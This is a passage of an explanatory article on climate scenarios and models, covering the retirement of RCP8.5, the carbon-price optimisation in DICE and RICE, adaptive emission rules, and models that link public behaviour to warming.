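| Warming in 2100, 5–95% range | 3.5–6.2 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |

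The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to 4.6–4.9 °C of warming, so this is the first time in four generations that the top of the range has fallen.

Roger Pielke Jr., a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, has criticised RCP8.5 for years. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), he counts only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and finds a fall from 7,380 to 3,438 billion tonnes. About 900 billion tonnes of that fall came after April, when modellers replaced the provisional version of High with the final one. Pielke also says the developers declared SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous round, implausible. They named only SSP5-8.5 in that sentence, but his inference is fair because they made High as high as they thought plausible, and net emissions in SSP3-7.0 are about a third higher than in High, at 5,140 billion tonnes.

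The world could still warm as much as it does in RCP8.5, but later. In the High scenario, people keep emitting after 2100, and Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at around 60%. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, around 2150 the world in that scenario reaches the temperature once projected for 2100.

### How much of the difference was progress

In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, King (2026), one of the scenario developers, credits climate action for the change. Pielke attributes it to assumptions about coal that were wrong from the beginning. Both explanations are partly right, and *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, May 2026) is the best attempt to estimate how much each contributes.

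They start from the difference between RCP8.5 and a world that keeps today's policies, which is about 1.7 °C in 2100. All of this would be progress only if the world had been heading for RCP8.5 in the first place. Instead they take the average of the no-policy baselines in the IPCC's scenario database, which is about 3.5 °C. Current policies lead to 2.8 °C in the provisional data, so policy and technology together have prevented about 0.7 °C. The remaining 1.0 °C comes from having measured against an extreme baseline. (The final data put current policies at 2.9 °C, which would reduce the progress to 0.6 °C.)

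Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody can know the true counterfactual, and their estimate could be wrong in either direction. The database dates from 2022, so modellers had already built some of the fall in clean energy costs into its baselines. An average taken in 2011 would probably have been higher, making the estimated progress larger. But if modellers overestimated coal use throughout the literature, not only in the highest scenarios, the 3.5 °C is too high and the progress smaller. The International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker published baselines of 3.5 and 3.6 °C before the Paris Agreement. These baselines support the average, although the analysts who produced them may have held the same views about coal.

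Dividing the 0.7 °C between policy and cheaper technology is harder still, because policy helped make the technology cheap. Hausfather and colleagues give solar power as an example. Bell Labs did early research in the 1950s, and the US government funded more in the 1970s. German and Japanese subsidies then created a market, and Chinese investment brought the price down further. Some of these governments had motives besides the climate. To estimate what would have happened without climate policy, a modeller has to guess what solar panels would cost if governments had never subsidised them for climate reasons, because no scenario database contains that figure.

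Population and income also differ between baselines, so coal does not account for all of the 1.0 °C. But critics attacked the coal assumption first and most often. Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the world might not have enough recoverable coal to follow RCP8.5. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich argues in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* that China's 2006 energy efficiency target should have ruled the scenario out before anyone published it.

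That date is hard to accept because, as McSweeney and colleagues note, global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the decade before 2011 and clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Coal use did not reach its mid-2010s peak until 2014. A modeller in 2011 had reason to include a world of rapidly growing coal use, though less reason to assume the growth would continue to 2100. Even scientists who defend the scenarios disagree about how plausible RCP8.5 was at the time. Chris Smith, one of the developers of the 2026 set, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues think a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, although a doubling was.

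In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026) also revives a criticism that the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel made of the "Business as Usual" scenario in the IPCC's first report, published in 1990. Ausubel argued that business as usual included technical progress. The world had been getting more energy from each tonne of carbon for most of a century without any climate policy, but the scenario's developers assumed that this would stop.

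Pielke applies the same test to the new High scenario. He finds its coal use extreme but plausible, at 1.5 times the 2025 level by 2100. He is less convinced by its carbon intensity, the carbon emitted per unit of energy. That intensity fell from 0.795 tonnes per kilowatt-year in 1900 to 0.516 in 2024, and Pielke extrapolates a fall to 0.370 by 2100. In the High scenario it is 0.471 in 2100, because the decline stops around 2050.

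His own figures weaken the extrapolation somewhat. Carbon intensity was 0.554 in 1990, so it has since fallen by only about 0.2% a year, half the long-run rate he uses. At that pace it would reach about 0.44 in 2100, much closer to High. Van Vuuren and colleagues also intend High to depart from current trends, for example because material shortages stop renewables from getting cheaper. That could justify slower progress, but it doesn't explain why the slowdown should begin in 2050.

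### The public reaction

American conservatives were criticising RCP8.5 well before its retirement. Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023, called on the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5. In a May 2025 executive order on scientific standards, the White House cited the scenario as an example of misleading science. It correctly said scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

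The April 2026 paper attracted wider attention after Pielke covered it in a post titled *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*. On 16 May, President Trump claimed in a post that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Fox News, the *New York Post* and other right-leaning outlets repeated the story, and many of them added that the IPCC had developed the scenario.

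McSweeney and colleagues corrected this three days later. The IPCC does not develop or own the scenarios, and it had published no statement that any of them was wrong. It had only commented on the new set, as any other reviewer might. People other than Trump's supporters made the same mistake about the IPCC. Pielke, in *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*, quotes a headline from the Swiss news site watson.ch that credited the "World Climate Council" with dropping the scenario.

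The factcheck is right about who made the scenarios and what they are for. It is a weaker response to the older complaint that researchers had presented RCP8.5 as likely, and McSweeney and colleagues concede that some papers did so. Hausfather, who co-wrote the factcheck, had been making that complaint since 2019.

Trump, like the researchers who had called RCP8.5 business as usual, mistook it for a prediction. The scenario describes a world without climate policy, so lower emissions in a world with climate policy can't show that it was wrong. Critics can still challenge its developers' assumptions about coal, because those are claims about what would happen without climate policy.

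Scientists also disagreed about how much the retirement mattered. RealClimate (2026) replied to Pielke that modellers adopt new scenarios in every round and had planned this set for years. That is true of the timing, but previous updates had left the top of the range almost unchanged. Pielke thinks that "tens of thousands of studies" now need careful reconsideration. This is probably too broad, since a study of how coral responds to 4 °C of warming remains useful no matter when the world gets that warm. Studies that used RCP8.5 to estimate the damage in a particular year, or the benefit of a policy, have a more serious problem.

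Pielke expects some researchers to treat High as the new baseline, although the developers explicitly warned against it. He suggests using the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as a reference, which is 2.3 to 3.0 °C by his figures. Medium is also conditional, and Hausfather warns that readers may be tempted to treat it as a forecast. Hausfather thinks governments will probably keep strengthening their policies, as they have for the past two decades.

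## Policy computed as the best choice

An optimal path is easy to mistake for a forecast, just as some people mistook RCP8.5, a no-policy baseline, for one. In DICE and related models, the carbon price rises if the modeller assumes more damage from warming. It rises because a higher price is then the best policy, not because the model simulates governments reacting to climate change.

### How DICE arrives at a carbon price

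Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version of the model, DICE-2023. A single planner acts for the whole world. In every five-year period the planner decides how much to save and what share of emissions, μ, to cut. The aim is to make welfare as large as possible:

W = Σ Lₜ · Πₜ · cₜ¹⁻ᵠ/(1 − φ)

Here L is population, c is consumption per person and Π is a discount factor that gives later periods less weight. The number φ determines how much less an extra dollar is worth to a rich generation than to a poor one. These choices produce a discount rate of about 4.5% a year in the near term, which then declines.

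Warming and emissions cuts each take a share of output. With the values in the working paper for the same model, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), the two shares are

damage = 0.00347 · T²

cost of cuts = θ · μ²·⁶

Damage is therefore 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7% at 4.5 °C. About half of the 3.1% comes from a survey of published studies, and one percentage point comes from a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The modellers added the last half point to allow for harm that nobody has measured reliably. In the second formula, θ is the cost of eliminating emissions, which falls from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100. Because of the exponent, each further cut costs more than the last, so halving emissions costs only about a sixth as much as eliminating them.

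The carbon price is the cost of avoiding one more tonne, or the slope of the cost curve. When μ reaches 1, that cost must equal the price b at which clean technology can replace the last fossil fuels. The slope is proportional to μ¹·⁶, so

p = b · μ¹·⁶

The planner compares p with the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted value of all future harm from one more tonne. If avoiding the tonne costs less than the harm, a larger cut raises welfare. The best μ makes p equal to the social cost of carbon. In DICE-2023, b is $515 a tonne in 2050 and the optimal cut that year is 39%, which gives a price of about $114. Barrage and Nordhaus report $115.

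| DICE-2023 run | Emissions cut, 2050 | Emissions cut, 2100 | Carbon price, 2050 | Warming in 2100 | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (current policies) | 10% | 22% | about $12 | 3.6 °C | n/a |
| Paris pledges, extended | 27% | 57% | $63 | about 3 °C | $85 trillion |
| Optimum | 39% | 84% | $115 | 2.6 °C | $120 trillion |
| Optimum with a 2 °C limit | 55% | 99% | $200 | 2.0 °C | $107 trillion |

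The baseline is warmer than the 2.9 °C that Hausfather calculates for current policies. DICE measures warming from 1765, which adds a little. It also represents all of today's policies as a small carbon price, under which emissions keep rising for decades.

The difference in welfare between the last two rows is small. Holding warming to 2 °C instead of 2.6 °C costs $12 trillion, or about 0.2% of the total value of future consumption in the model, although the carbon price in 2050 is 74% higher. Even a world government that accepted every assumption in DICE would have little reason to insist on one policy over the other.

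### Least-cost paths to a target

DICE can also compute the kind of least-cost path that process-based models use. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* does this with a modified version of DICE. The carbon price is then set at the level that meets the chosen temperature target. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that a strict temperature limit has the same effect as assuming that damage rises very sharply at that limit.

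When Barrage and Nordhaus tried to model a 1.5 °C limit, the implied social cost of carbon was $3,557 a tonne for 2020 and $16,552 for 2050. Emissions would have had to fall almost to zero within five years, and the modellers concluded that the target was infeasible. The $16,552 figure is clearly not a prediction of future tax rates. The $200 price for 2 °C looks more like something governments might adopt, but the modellers obtained it in the same way, so it isn't a prediction either.

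*Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* explains that DICE assumes perfect foresight. The planner therefore knows from the beginning how costly each level of warming will be and never has to respond to unexpected warming.

### Planners who learn

Modellers often deal with uncertainty through Monte Carlo simulation, running a model thousands of times with different parameter values. Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks of climate* that when modellers use this method to find the best policy, each run assumes perfect knowledge. Suppose the best carbon price today would be $20 in a mild climate and $180 in a severe one. Modellers would get $20 from some runs and $180 from others, but no run would give the best price for a planner who doesn't know which climate to expect.

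Stochastic optimisation adds the planner's uncertainty to the model. The planner has to choose one price now but can change it as evidence arrives, so the solution has the form of a response function, a rule that gives the best policy for every situation the planner might face.

Cai describes a model of this kind called DSICE, which adds random economic shocks and tipping points to DICE. The probability of tipping in a given period is

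1 − exp(−λ(T − T₀))

when the temperature T is above a threshold T₀, and zero otherwise. The hazard rate λ sets how quickly the risk grows with warming. Before any tipping, the social cost of carbon is significantly higher than in DICE, because emissions cuts can prevent or delay the event. Once tipping begins, it drops immediately, even though most of the damage is still to come, because there is no longer anything to prevent. With several tipping points that affect each other, passing one can instead raise the social cost of carbon abruptly, if it makes the others more likely. In a version with five interacting tipping points, the initial value was nearly eight times as high.

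The planner therefore responds to events, but not necessarily as a real government would. In a model with a single tipping point, the best policy is to lower the carbon tax just after an ice sheet begins to collapse, whereas a government facing frightened voters might raise it. A forecaster who used the planner's rule to predict policy could get even the direction of the change wrong.

Adaptive rules can still improve policy advice. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Objective Climate Policies Align Mitigation and Adaptation Strategies*, Carlino, Tavoni and Castelletti (2022) found that a policy fixed at the start can bring emissions cuts into conflict with adaptation, because rising damage diverts money to protecting people from the effects of warming. In their study, policies that adjust as conditions change resolve the conflict.

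### Regions acting in their own interest

DICE has one decision-maker for the whole world, but national governments make most climate policy. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) addresses this with RICE, a model that divides the world economy into regions. The paper computes what the regions would do if they cooperated and what each would do in its own interest.

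For the self-interested case, the computer starts with a guess at every region's emissions cuts. It then cycles through the regions, finding the best policy for each while holding the others fixed, until no region would change its policy. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which each region's policy is the best reply to all the others.

If a tonne of emissions does harm dᵢ to region i, that region's best self-interested carbon price is about dᵢ. Cooperating regions would charge the total harm to all regions. With ten identical regions, the self-interested price would be a tenth of the cooperative one. Some regions in RICE consist of many countries, so Nordhaus and Yang had each country count only its own share of the region's benefit. In a region of 38 similar countries, that share is 1/38.

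In the model, the average carbon price in 2000 was $0.24 per tonne of carbon when countries acted in their own interest, compared with $6.19 when they cooperated. Acting alone, the European Union would charge $0.86, the United States $0.65 and the smallest countries about a cent. Without any policy, the world would warm by 3.06 °C by 2100. Self-interested policies reduced this warming by 0.09 °C and cooperative policies by 0.22 °C. The United States gained less from cooperation than from everyone acting alone, so it would have little reason to join unless other countries paid it to.

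Nordhaus and Yang meant the self-interested case to describe how nations would choose policies in practice, writing that RICE takes "a positive point of view". They thought this case correctly predicted that rich regions would make the largest efforts, but their estimate of the size of those efforts has been less accurate. They calculated that no country acting in its own interest would charge more than $2 per tonne of carbon, even by 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that current policies already amount to a world average of about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or $22 per tonne of carbon. Even after allowing for inflation, this is several times the 1996 ceiling. Governments may have cooperated more than the self-interested case assumes, or acted for reasons other than the climate. Estimates of climate damage have also risen since 1996, which would raise the self-interested price.

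Newer damage estimates change the result considerably. In *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* (2021), Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues built a 57-region version in which warming slows economic growth.

| RICE50+ case | Warming in 2100 | 10th–90th percentile range |
|---|---|---|
| No emissions cuts | 3.65 °C | 2.99–4.49 °C |
| Each region in its own interest | 3.0 °C | 2.10–4.19 °C |
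| Full cooperation | 1.8 °C | 1.53–2.31 °C |

Self-interest now prevents about 0.65 °C of warming. Gazzotti and colleagues argue that the self-interested case is a better baseline than no action, since countries would do something about the harm to themselves. They compared the model with countries' pledges for 2030 and found most pledges closer to self-interest than to cooperation. The European Union's pledge was closer to the cooperative level, while India promised less than the model calculated to be in its own interest. The comparison is a useful check, but it tests the model against promises, not against what governments did. The 3 °C result is close to Hausfather's estimate for current policies, but with a range about two degrees wide, the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

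Each region in RICE chooses its best reply on the assumption that its own policy has no effect on anyone else's. Nordhaus and Yang thought this sensible for a country like Chad but less realistic for China or the United States, whose choices influence others. They left such reactions out because, once a modeller allows them, "the possibilities become unlimited". Later models have added other complications. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (Cai, Brock and colleagues, 2019), for example, studies cooperating and competing regions in a model with random shocks and the movement of heat from the equator to the poles.

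### Resetting emissions every five years

A rule for adjusting policy to warming doesn't need a measure of welfare. Terhaar, Frölicher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive emission reduction approach to reach any global warming target*, propose one that uses only observed temperatures and statistics on emissions and on the energy that greenhouse gases trap. It follows the timetable of the Paris Agreement, under which countries review their collective progress every five years. At each review, the method has three steps:

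1. Estimate how much of the warming so far people have caused, and subtract it from the target.
2. Divide past warming by past emissions to get the warming per tonne, and use this ratio to calculate how much more people can emit.
3. Spread that budget over the coming years along the smoothest possible curve, on the assumption that gradual changes are easier to carry out.

Suppose, for illustration, that people have emitted 2,400 billion tonnes and caused 1.2 °C of warming. At 0.5 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, a 1.5 °C target leaves 600 billion tonnes. Over the next five years the world emits 200 billion, which should leave 400 billion. But if warming has reached 1.35 °C by then, warming per tonne has risen and the remaining budget is only about 290 billion, so the new curve has to fall faster.

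Terhaar and colleagues tested the method in nine versions of a climate model. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by 1.9 °C in the least sensitive version and by 5.7 °C in the most sensitive. In every version, warming came within 0.2 °C of the target in the second half of this century, but the emissions paths differed greatly. For a 2 °C target, emissions reached zero in 2070 in the central version, and at dates ranging from 2050 to after 2300 in the others. The strong response in the first section's worked example produced the same pattern.

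The rule is a response function from observed warming to emissions, but it prescribes what governments should do. In a University of Exeter announcement, Fortunat Joos, one of the rule's developers, compared it to a thermostat. Unlike a boiler wired to a thermostat, however, governments are not bound to follow the new emissions curve. In the tests, emissions could deviate from the prescribed cuts and later reviews corrected for the difference, but the method cannot handle a government that ignores every review.

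### Why an optimum is not a forecast

All of these models except the adaptive rule replace politics with a planner. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) describes the economy in DICE as one firm and one consumer who lives forever. That consumer both pays for the emissions cuts and enjoys the benefits. In reality, a coal miner may lose a job so that someone not yet born can avoid a flood, and only the miner can vote. In RICE, the regions can disagree, but each still has a single planner who pursues one goal and can carry out any decision.

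The planner in the DICE-2023 optimum also has authority over every country, and all of them adopt the same carbon price starting in 2025. Barrage and Nordhaus call these assumptions "highly optimistic" and expect some countries not to take part. The year 2025 has passed without a global carbon price, so the optimal path would already have failed as a forecast.

They intend the optimum as an "efficiency benchmark" for judging other policies, not as a forecast, and it works well for that purpose. For example, the extended Paris pledges achieve $85 trillion of the possible $120 trillion gain, or about 71%. This comparison shows how much the world loses by choosing weaker policies, whether or not any government would choose the best one.

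In their working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus also interpret optimisation descriptively, as a way to simulate competitive markets. This is reasonable for saving and investment, where people act for their own benefit. It doesn't extend to the carbon price, because without climate policy, emitters pay nothing for the harm their emissions do to others. To describe where the world is heading, Barrage and Nordhaus use the baseline, in which they enter the carbon price by hand as an exogenous input. The policy that DICE computes is therefore prescriptive.

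### Disputed inputs

Rising and colleagues report that the economist Robert Pindyck criticized the benchmark in 2013, arguing that modellers often choose parameters so that the damage from modest warming agrees with common wisdom. If so, the model's precise result partly reflects what its builders already believed. Pindyck concluded that the models' shortcomings made them nearly useless for policy analysis.

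In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate. For 2020, it is $485 a tonne at a constant rate of 1%, $176 at 2% and $32 at 5%. The rate has such a large effect because most of the harm is far in the future: $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today at 1%, but less than $8 at 5%. Experts disagree on the rate, and the choice affects whether limiting warming to 2 °C passes a cost–benefit test. Barrage and Nordhaus find that it does at 2%, the median rate recommended in a survey of experts that Cai cites.

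The damage formula matters too, especially for extreme warming. The DICE-2023 formula puts the loss from 6 °C of warming at 12.5% of output, while the economist Martin Weitzman proposed one that puts it at half. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their formula is not suited to warming above 4 °C. According to Gazzotti and colleagues, the standard optimum in the previous version of DICE was 3.5 °C of warming in 2100, almost a degree more than in DICE-2023. Much of the change comes from the damage estimate, which nearly doubled.

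Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that better data, climate science and computing have since weakened Pindyck's criticism. This is convincing for damage estimates and the speed at which carbon warms the planet, which researchers can measure, but less so for the discount rate, because none of these advances can determine how much people today owe to people in 2150. Barrage and Nordhaus's finding that different models give similar results when they use the same discount rate is a better defence, because it lets readers see which value judgement separates the estimates and choose their own. A forecaster has a different problem, because governments may not apply a consistent discount rate.

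### Adding political and institutional limits

Some modellers want to bring politics into the models. *Climate policy models need to get real about people* (Peng, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) was written by political economists and modellers, including Detlef van Vuuren, who leads the work on the new scenarios. They point to France, where a planned fuel tax increase helped set off mass protests in 2018 and the government backed down. Many politicians now prefer rules such as fuel-economy standards, whose costs voters notice less, but a model that searches for the cheapest policy would usually choose the tax. Politics can also speed up climate action, since subsidies for wind and solar power created industries that favour further investment in renewables.

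Peng and colleagues list eight political influences that modellers could include, among them public opinion, trust in institutions and the competence of government. They rate possible changes to the models by usefulness and difficulty. Data on the age of power plants would be easy to add and would help show how fast a country's emissions can change, while the quality of government is hard to express in equations. They warn that large additions can make it hard to tell which factors drive a model's results, so they recommend several specialised models instead of one that covers everything. A few researchers have since built opinion or voting into their models.

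DICE-2023 limits how fast policy can tighten. The share of emissions cut can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, so the world could go from 5% in 2020 to 100% by about 2060. But Barrage and Nordhaus took the limit from detailed energy models run with extremely high carbon prices, so it reflects how fast the technology can change more than what governments can administer or legislatures will pass.

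A limit based on institutions would probably be tighter. Suppose governments could manage only half the pace, or six points every five years. By 2050 they could cut 41% of emissions, which is enough for the DICE optimum (39%) but not for the 2 °C run (55%). To follow the 2 °C path, governments would have to average more than eight points every five years between 2020 and 2050. In the current-policy baseline they average less than one. The chance of staying below 2 °C therefore depends heavily on how likely governments are to speed up, and DICE assigns no probability to that.

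## Emissions behaviour that responds to extreme weather

The planner in DICE cuts emissions because a calculation shows that the benefits exceed the costs. A small group of models instead represents people who live through heatwaves, worry about them and change what they do. The ecologist Brian Beckage and eleven colleagues built the best-known one, the Climate Social Model, and presented it in 2018 in *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change*. They joined a psychological model to C-ROADS, a simple climate model that calculates global temperature from emissions.

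The Climate Social Model groups new laws with the other lasting changes that a worried population makes, such as insulating houses and buying hybrid cars, and gives only their combined effect. Because it has no separate government, its response function relates weather to emissions without showing how much of a cut comes from policy.

### From a heatwave to a change in emissions

The psychological half uses the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, people mostly do what they intend, and their intentions depend on their attitude to the action, on whether they think other people do it or approve of it (the perceived social norm), and on how easy they think it would be (perceived behavioural control). A commuter may believe trains are better for the climate and have colleagues who take them, but still drive because the nearest station is an hour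 away.

The model starts each year by converting the global temperature into an average number of extreme heat events. It then draws the actual number for that year at random, so a warm decade can still contain a year with few events.

People notice only the events that exceed what they have got used to, and they gradually forget them. In symbols,

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ − Mₜ/τ + (Eₜ − Ēₜ)

where M is the number of events in memory, E is this year's number, Ē is the average over recent years and τ is the "time to forget". With τ = 10, people lose a tenth of their remaining memories each year.

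In this model, concern depends more on the pace of warming than on its level. Suppose the number of heatwaves per year rises by one every five years, and people compare each year with the average of the previous nine. Each year brings one more heatwave than they expect, and with τ = 10 their memory levels off at ten events. If the warming stops, the surplus disappears within a decade and the memory fades, even though heatwaves remain as frequent as they were when it stopped.

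The remembered events determine how much risk people perceive. People's attitude depends on this perceived risk and on their belief that their own choices can affect emissions. The model combines attitude with the social norm, and perceived control limits how much of the result turns into behaviour. The outcome is a percentage cut or increase in emissions. Total emissions can't change by more than 5% in a year or fall below 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. C-ROADS then computes the new temperature, and the cycle starts again.

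### The 766,656 simulations

Beckage and colleagues ran the model 766,656 times, each time with a different combination of settings. C-ROADS alone projects 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. With the social model attached, its projections ranged from 3.4 to 6.2 °C.

Warming depended greatly on whether people's changes in behaviour lasted. When people made only easily reversible changes, such as turning down the thermostat or driving less, warming stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 °C. Lasting changes produced the full range of 3.4 to 6.2 °C.

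Much of this contrast comes from how the model adds up the cuts. Suppose people are worried enough to cut emissions by 1% each year. If the cuts are reversible, emissions are still only 1% lower after 80 years, and the world has avoided less than one year's worth of emissions. If each cut lasts and people add another every year, emissions end up 80% lower, and the world has avoided 32 years' worth with the same level of concern. This is a sound argument for lasting measures such as insulation over reversible ones such as adjusting the thermostat, but the size of the difference depends on assuming that a household that has insulated its roof will find an equally large cut to make the next year.

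The shape of the response also mattered. The modellers didn't know how strongly people react as extreme weather becomes more common, so they tried three response curves.

| Response form | How people react to more extremes | Warming in 2100 | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Strongly to the first increase, then little more | 3.4–6.2 °C | 2.8 °C |
| Linear | In steady proportion | 3.4–5.9 °C | 2.5 °C |
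| Cubic | Hardly at first, then strongly | 3.6–5.2 °C | 1.6 °C |

Timing explains much of the difference. Adding a lasting 1% cut every year from 2020 avoids 32 years' worth of emissions by 2100, while starting in 2060 avoids only eight. A population with a cubic response may eventually react very strongly, but it spends decades emitting almost as much as it would have anyway, and most model runs with this response end near the baseline.

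People's response to extreme weather is hard to forecast from its final strength alone. Two modellers could agree on how people would behave in a world with constant heatwaves and still disagree about warming in 2100, because they expect the response to begin at different times.

### Why some runs end hotter

Perceived social norms can raise emissions as well as lower them. The hottest runs combined lasting changes, a logistic response and high perceived control with weak norms for cutting emissions. People in these runs thought high emissions were normal and felt able to act on that belief, so they emitted more, and the increases accumulated. Fast forgetting was also more common among the hotter runs. The coolest runs also had lasting changes, a logistic response and high perceived control, but their norms strongly favoured cuts.

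If people feel unable to act, norms make little difference and warming returns towards 4.9 °C. A slightly unfavourable norm doesn't necessarily raise emissions, because the growing number of extreme weather events can improve attitudes enough to outweigh it.

In any one run, the model uses the same curve for people's reaction to extreme weather and for combining the other social influences. The logistic form therefore makes people respond faster to a bad norm as well as to a heatwave, which is one reason its results reach furthest at both ends of the range. Comparing the curves shows that their shape matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the reaction to weather. Beckage and colleagues suggest that scientists who quickly link particular disasters to climate change could move the public towards a logistic response, but their results imply that this would help only where norms and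 perceived control are favourable.

Louis Gross, one of the modellers, told the University of Vermont in *New climate change model may provide hope* that the key result was "some rational basis for hope". The runs show that a response could prevent up to 1.5 °C of warming, but they also include increases of up to 1.3 °C. The average of all 766,656 runs is 4.9 °C, the same as without any social model. The runs are therefore a reason for hope only if there is other evidence that the favourable settings are the realistic ones.

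The paper's comparison of behavioural and physical uncertainty needs similar care. Beckage and colleagues conclude that the two are similar in size and deserve similar effort, since the behavioural range is 2.8 °C wide and the physical range, from 2.9 to 6.4 °C, is 3.5 °C wide. They obtained the physical range by running C-ROADS without the social model and varying climate sensitivity within limits that the IPCC had judged likely. The behavioural range, however, spans the most extreme results from settings that the modellers chose themselves. If they had tried a narrower set of norms, behaviour would have looked less important.

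The coolest run is still half a degree warmer than Hausfather's central estimate of 2.9 °C for a world that keeps the policies of 2025. Part of the reason is the floor of 20 billion tonnes. Removing it lowered the minimum by a further 0.6 °C. Another reason is that the baseline was about as hot as the extreme scenarios that researchers have since retired.

### Effective climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. With some settings of the Climate Social Model, a climate with a sensitivity of 6 °C behaved like one with a sensitivity of 3.3 °C. Beckage and colleagues call the lower number the effective climate sensitivity.

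As in the first section's worked example, extreme weather becomes common sooner in a more sensitive climate, so people cut emissions more.

Each tonne emitted still warms the planet as much as before, and if people stopped responding, the full sensitivity of 6 °C would apply again. The lower figure therefore describes the climate combined with a particular population's response to it. Using it in place of the physical value in a model that already has its own policy response would count the response twice.

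### Learning from other people

People in the Climate Social Model don't learn from one another, and the modeller fixes the social norm for the whole run. Thomas Bury, Chris Bauch and Madhur Anand criticised both features in 2019 in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, where their own model lets norms emerge from what people do.

Their population consists of mitigators, a share x, and non-mitigators. Global emissions are a baseline multiplied by (1 − x). Each person meets others at a rate κ, and may copy someone whose behaviour looks more worthwhile. The share of mitigators then changes as

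dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[f(T*) − β + δ(2x − 1)]

Here f is the perceived cost of warming, β is the net cost of mitigating and δ is the strength of social norms. T* is the temperature people expect, which they estimate by extending the trend of the past ten years. The factor x(1 − x) is small when nearly everyone behaves alike, because few people then meet anyone who behaves differently.

The last term rewards people for being in the majority. At the start of the simulation in 2014, only 5% of people are mitigators, so 2x − 1 is −0.9. If β and δ are both 1, the perceived cost of warming has to exceed 1.9 before mitigation spreads. If half the population were mitigators, it would only have to exceed 1. Norms therefore hold back change for decades while few people mitigate. They add little later, because by then warming alone would be enough to make people switch.

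Faster learning spreads mitigation sooner and lowers peak warming. If the bracket stayed at 1, the share of mitigators would take about 150 years to grow from 5% to 50% at the lowest value of κ that Bury and colleagues considered, and about 15 years at the highest. In their simulations, global warming peaked at 2.2 °C when people learned very quickly and at 3.5 °C when learning took about a generation, which the researchers thought more realistic.

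Peak temperature also fell by 0.6 °C when people looked ten years further ahead than in the standard case, and rose by 1 °C when they looked ten years less far ahead. Reducing the cost parameter β by 67% raised the share of mitigators in 2060 from 10% to 90%.

A carbon tax enters this model only through β, a value the modeller chooses. People's behaviour changes within the model but cannot affect the tax, so even a population of convinced mitigators has no way to vote for a higher one.

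Adding a social response to a climate model can reverse the effect of slightly weaker sunlight. Weaker sunlight always lowers the peak temperature in the climate model alone, but it can raise the peak in the coupled model, because slower warming gives people less reason to act while carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. Bury and colleagues conclude that a physical measure that seems helpful could do more harm than good.

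Bury and colleagues also chose an S-shaped curve for the perceived cost of warming. Because emissions had hardly responded to warming so far, they placed the curve so that people react slowly until warming approaches a critical temperature. In the Climate Social Model, Beckage and colleagues placed their logistic curve, which is also S-shaped, so that people react strongly to the first additional extremes. Models with the same type of curve can therefore predict different responses, depending on how far along the curve they place the world today.

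### Newer models

Bauch, Anand and others have since divided the world into five regions. *Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys to estimate support for action and energy prices to estimate its cost. In its baseline, mitigation has majority support in Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and Africa soon after 2030. The rich countries of the OECD reach a majority only in about 2060, and support in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union almost vanishes by 2090.

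In this model, faster learning speeds the spread of whichever view currently looks more worthwhile, so it helps in Asia but hastens the collapse of support in the former Soviet region. Regions can also benefit from each other's emissions cuts without contributing, since cuts in one region slow the warming that would have persuaded people in another.

Peak warming varies by several degrees depending on these interactions. However, Punnavajhala and colleagues calibrated the remaining social parameters so that the model's emissions matched RCP2.6 in the best case, RCP4.5 in the baseline and RCP8.5 in the worst case. Much of the spread between the three cases therefore comes from those existing scenarios, so the model isn't independent evidence about how likely RCP8.5 was.

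Other successors test or extend the 2019 model. *When Simple is Enough, Binary Models Capture Social Complexity* (2025) replaces the two types of people with 100 grades of opinion and finds that this hardly changes temperature or mitigation. *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (2025) finds that social learning can delay a tipping point indefinitely, while the cost of mitigation and the strength of norms do little to prevent one. But in the 2019 model, lower costs greatly accelerated the spread of mitigation. How much each cause matters evidently depends on which outcome the modeller measures, even within one family of models.

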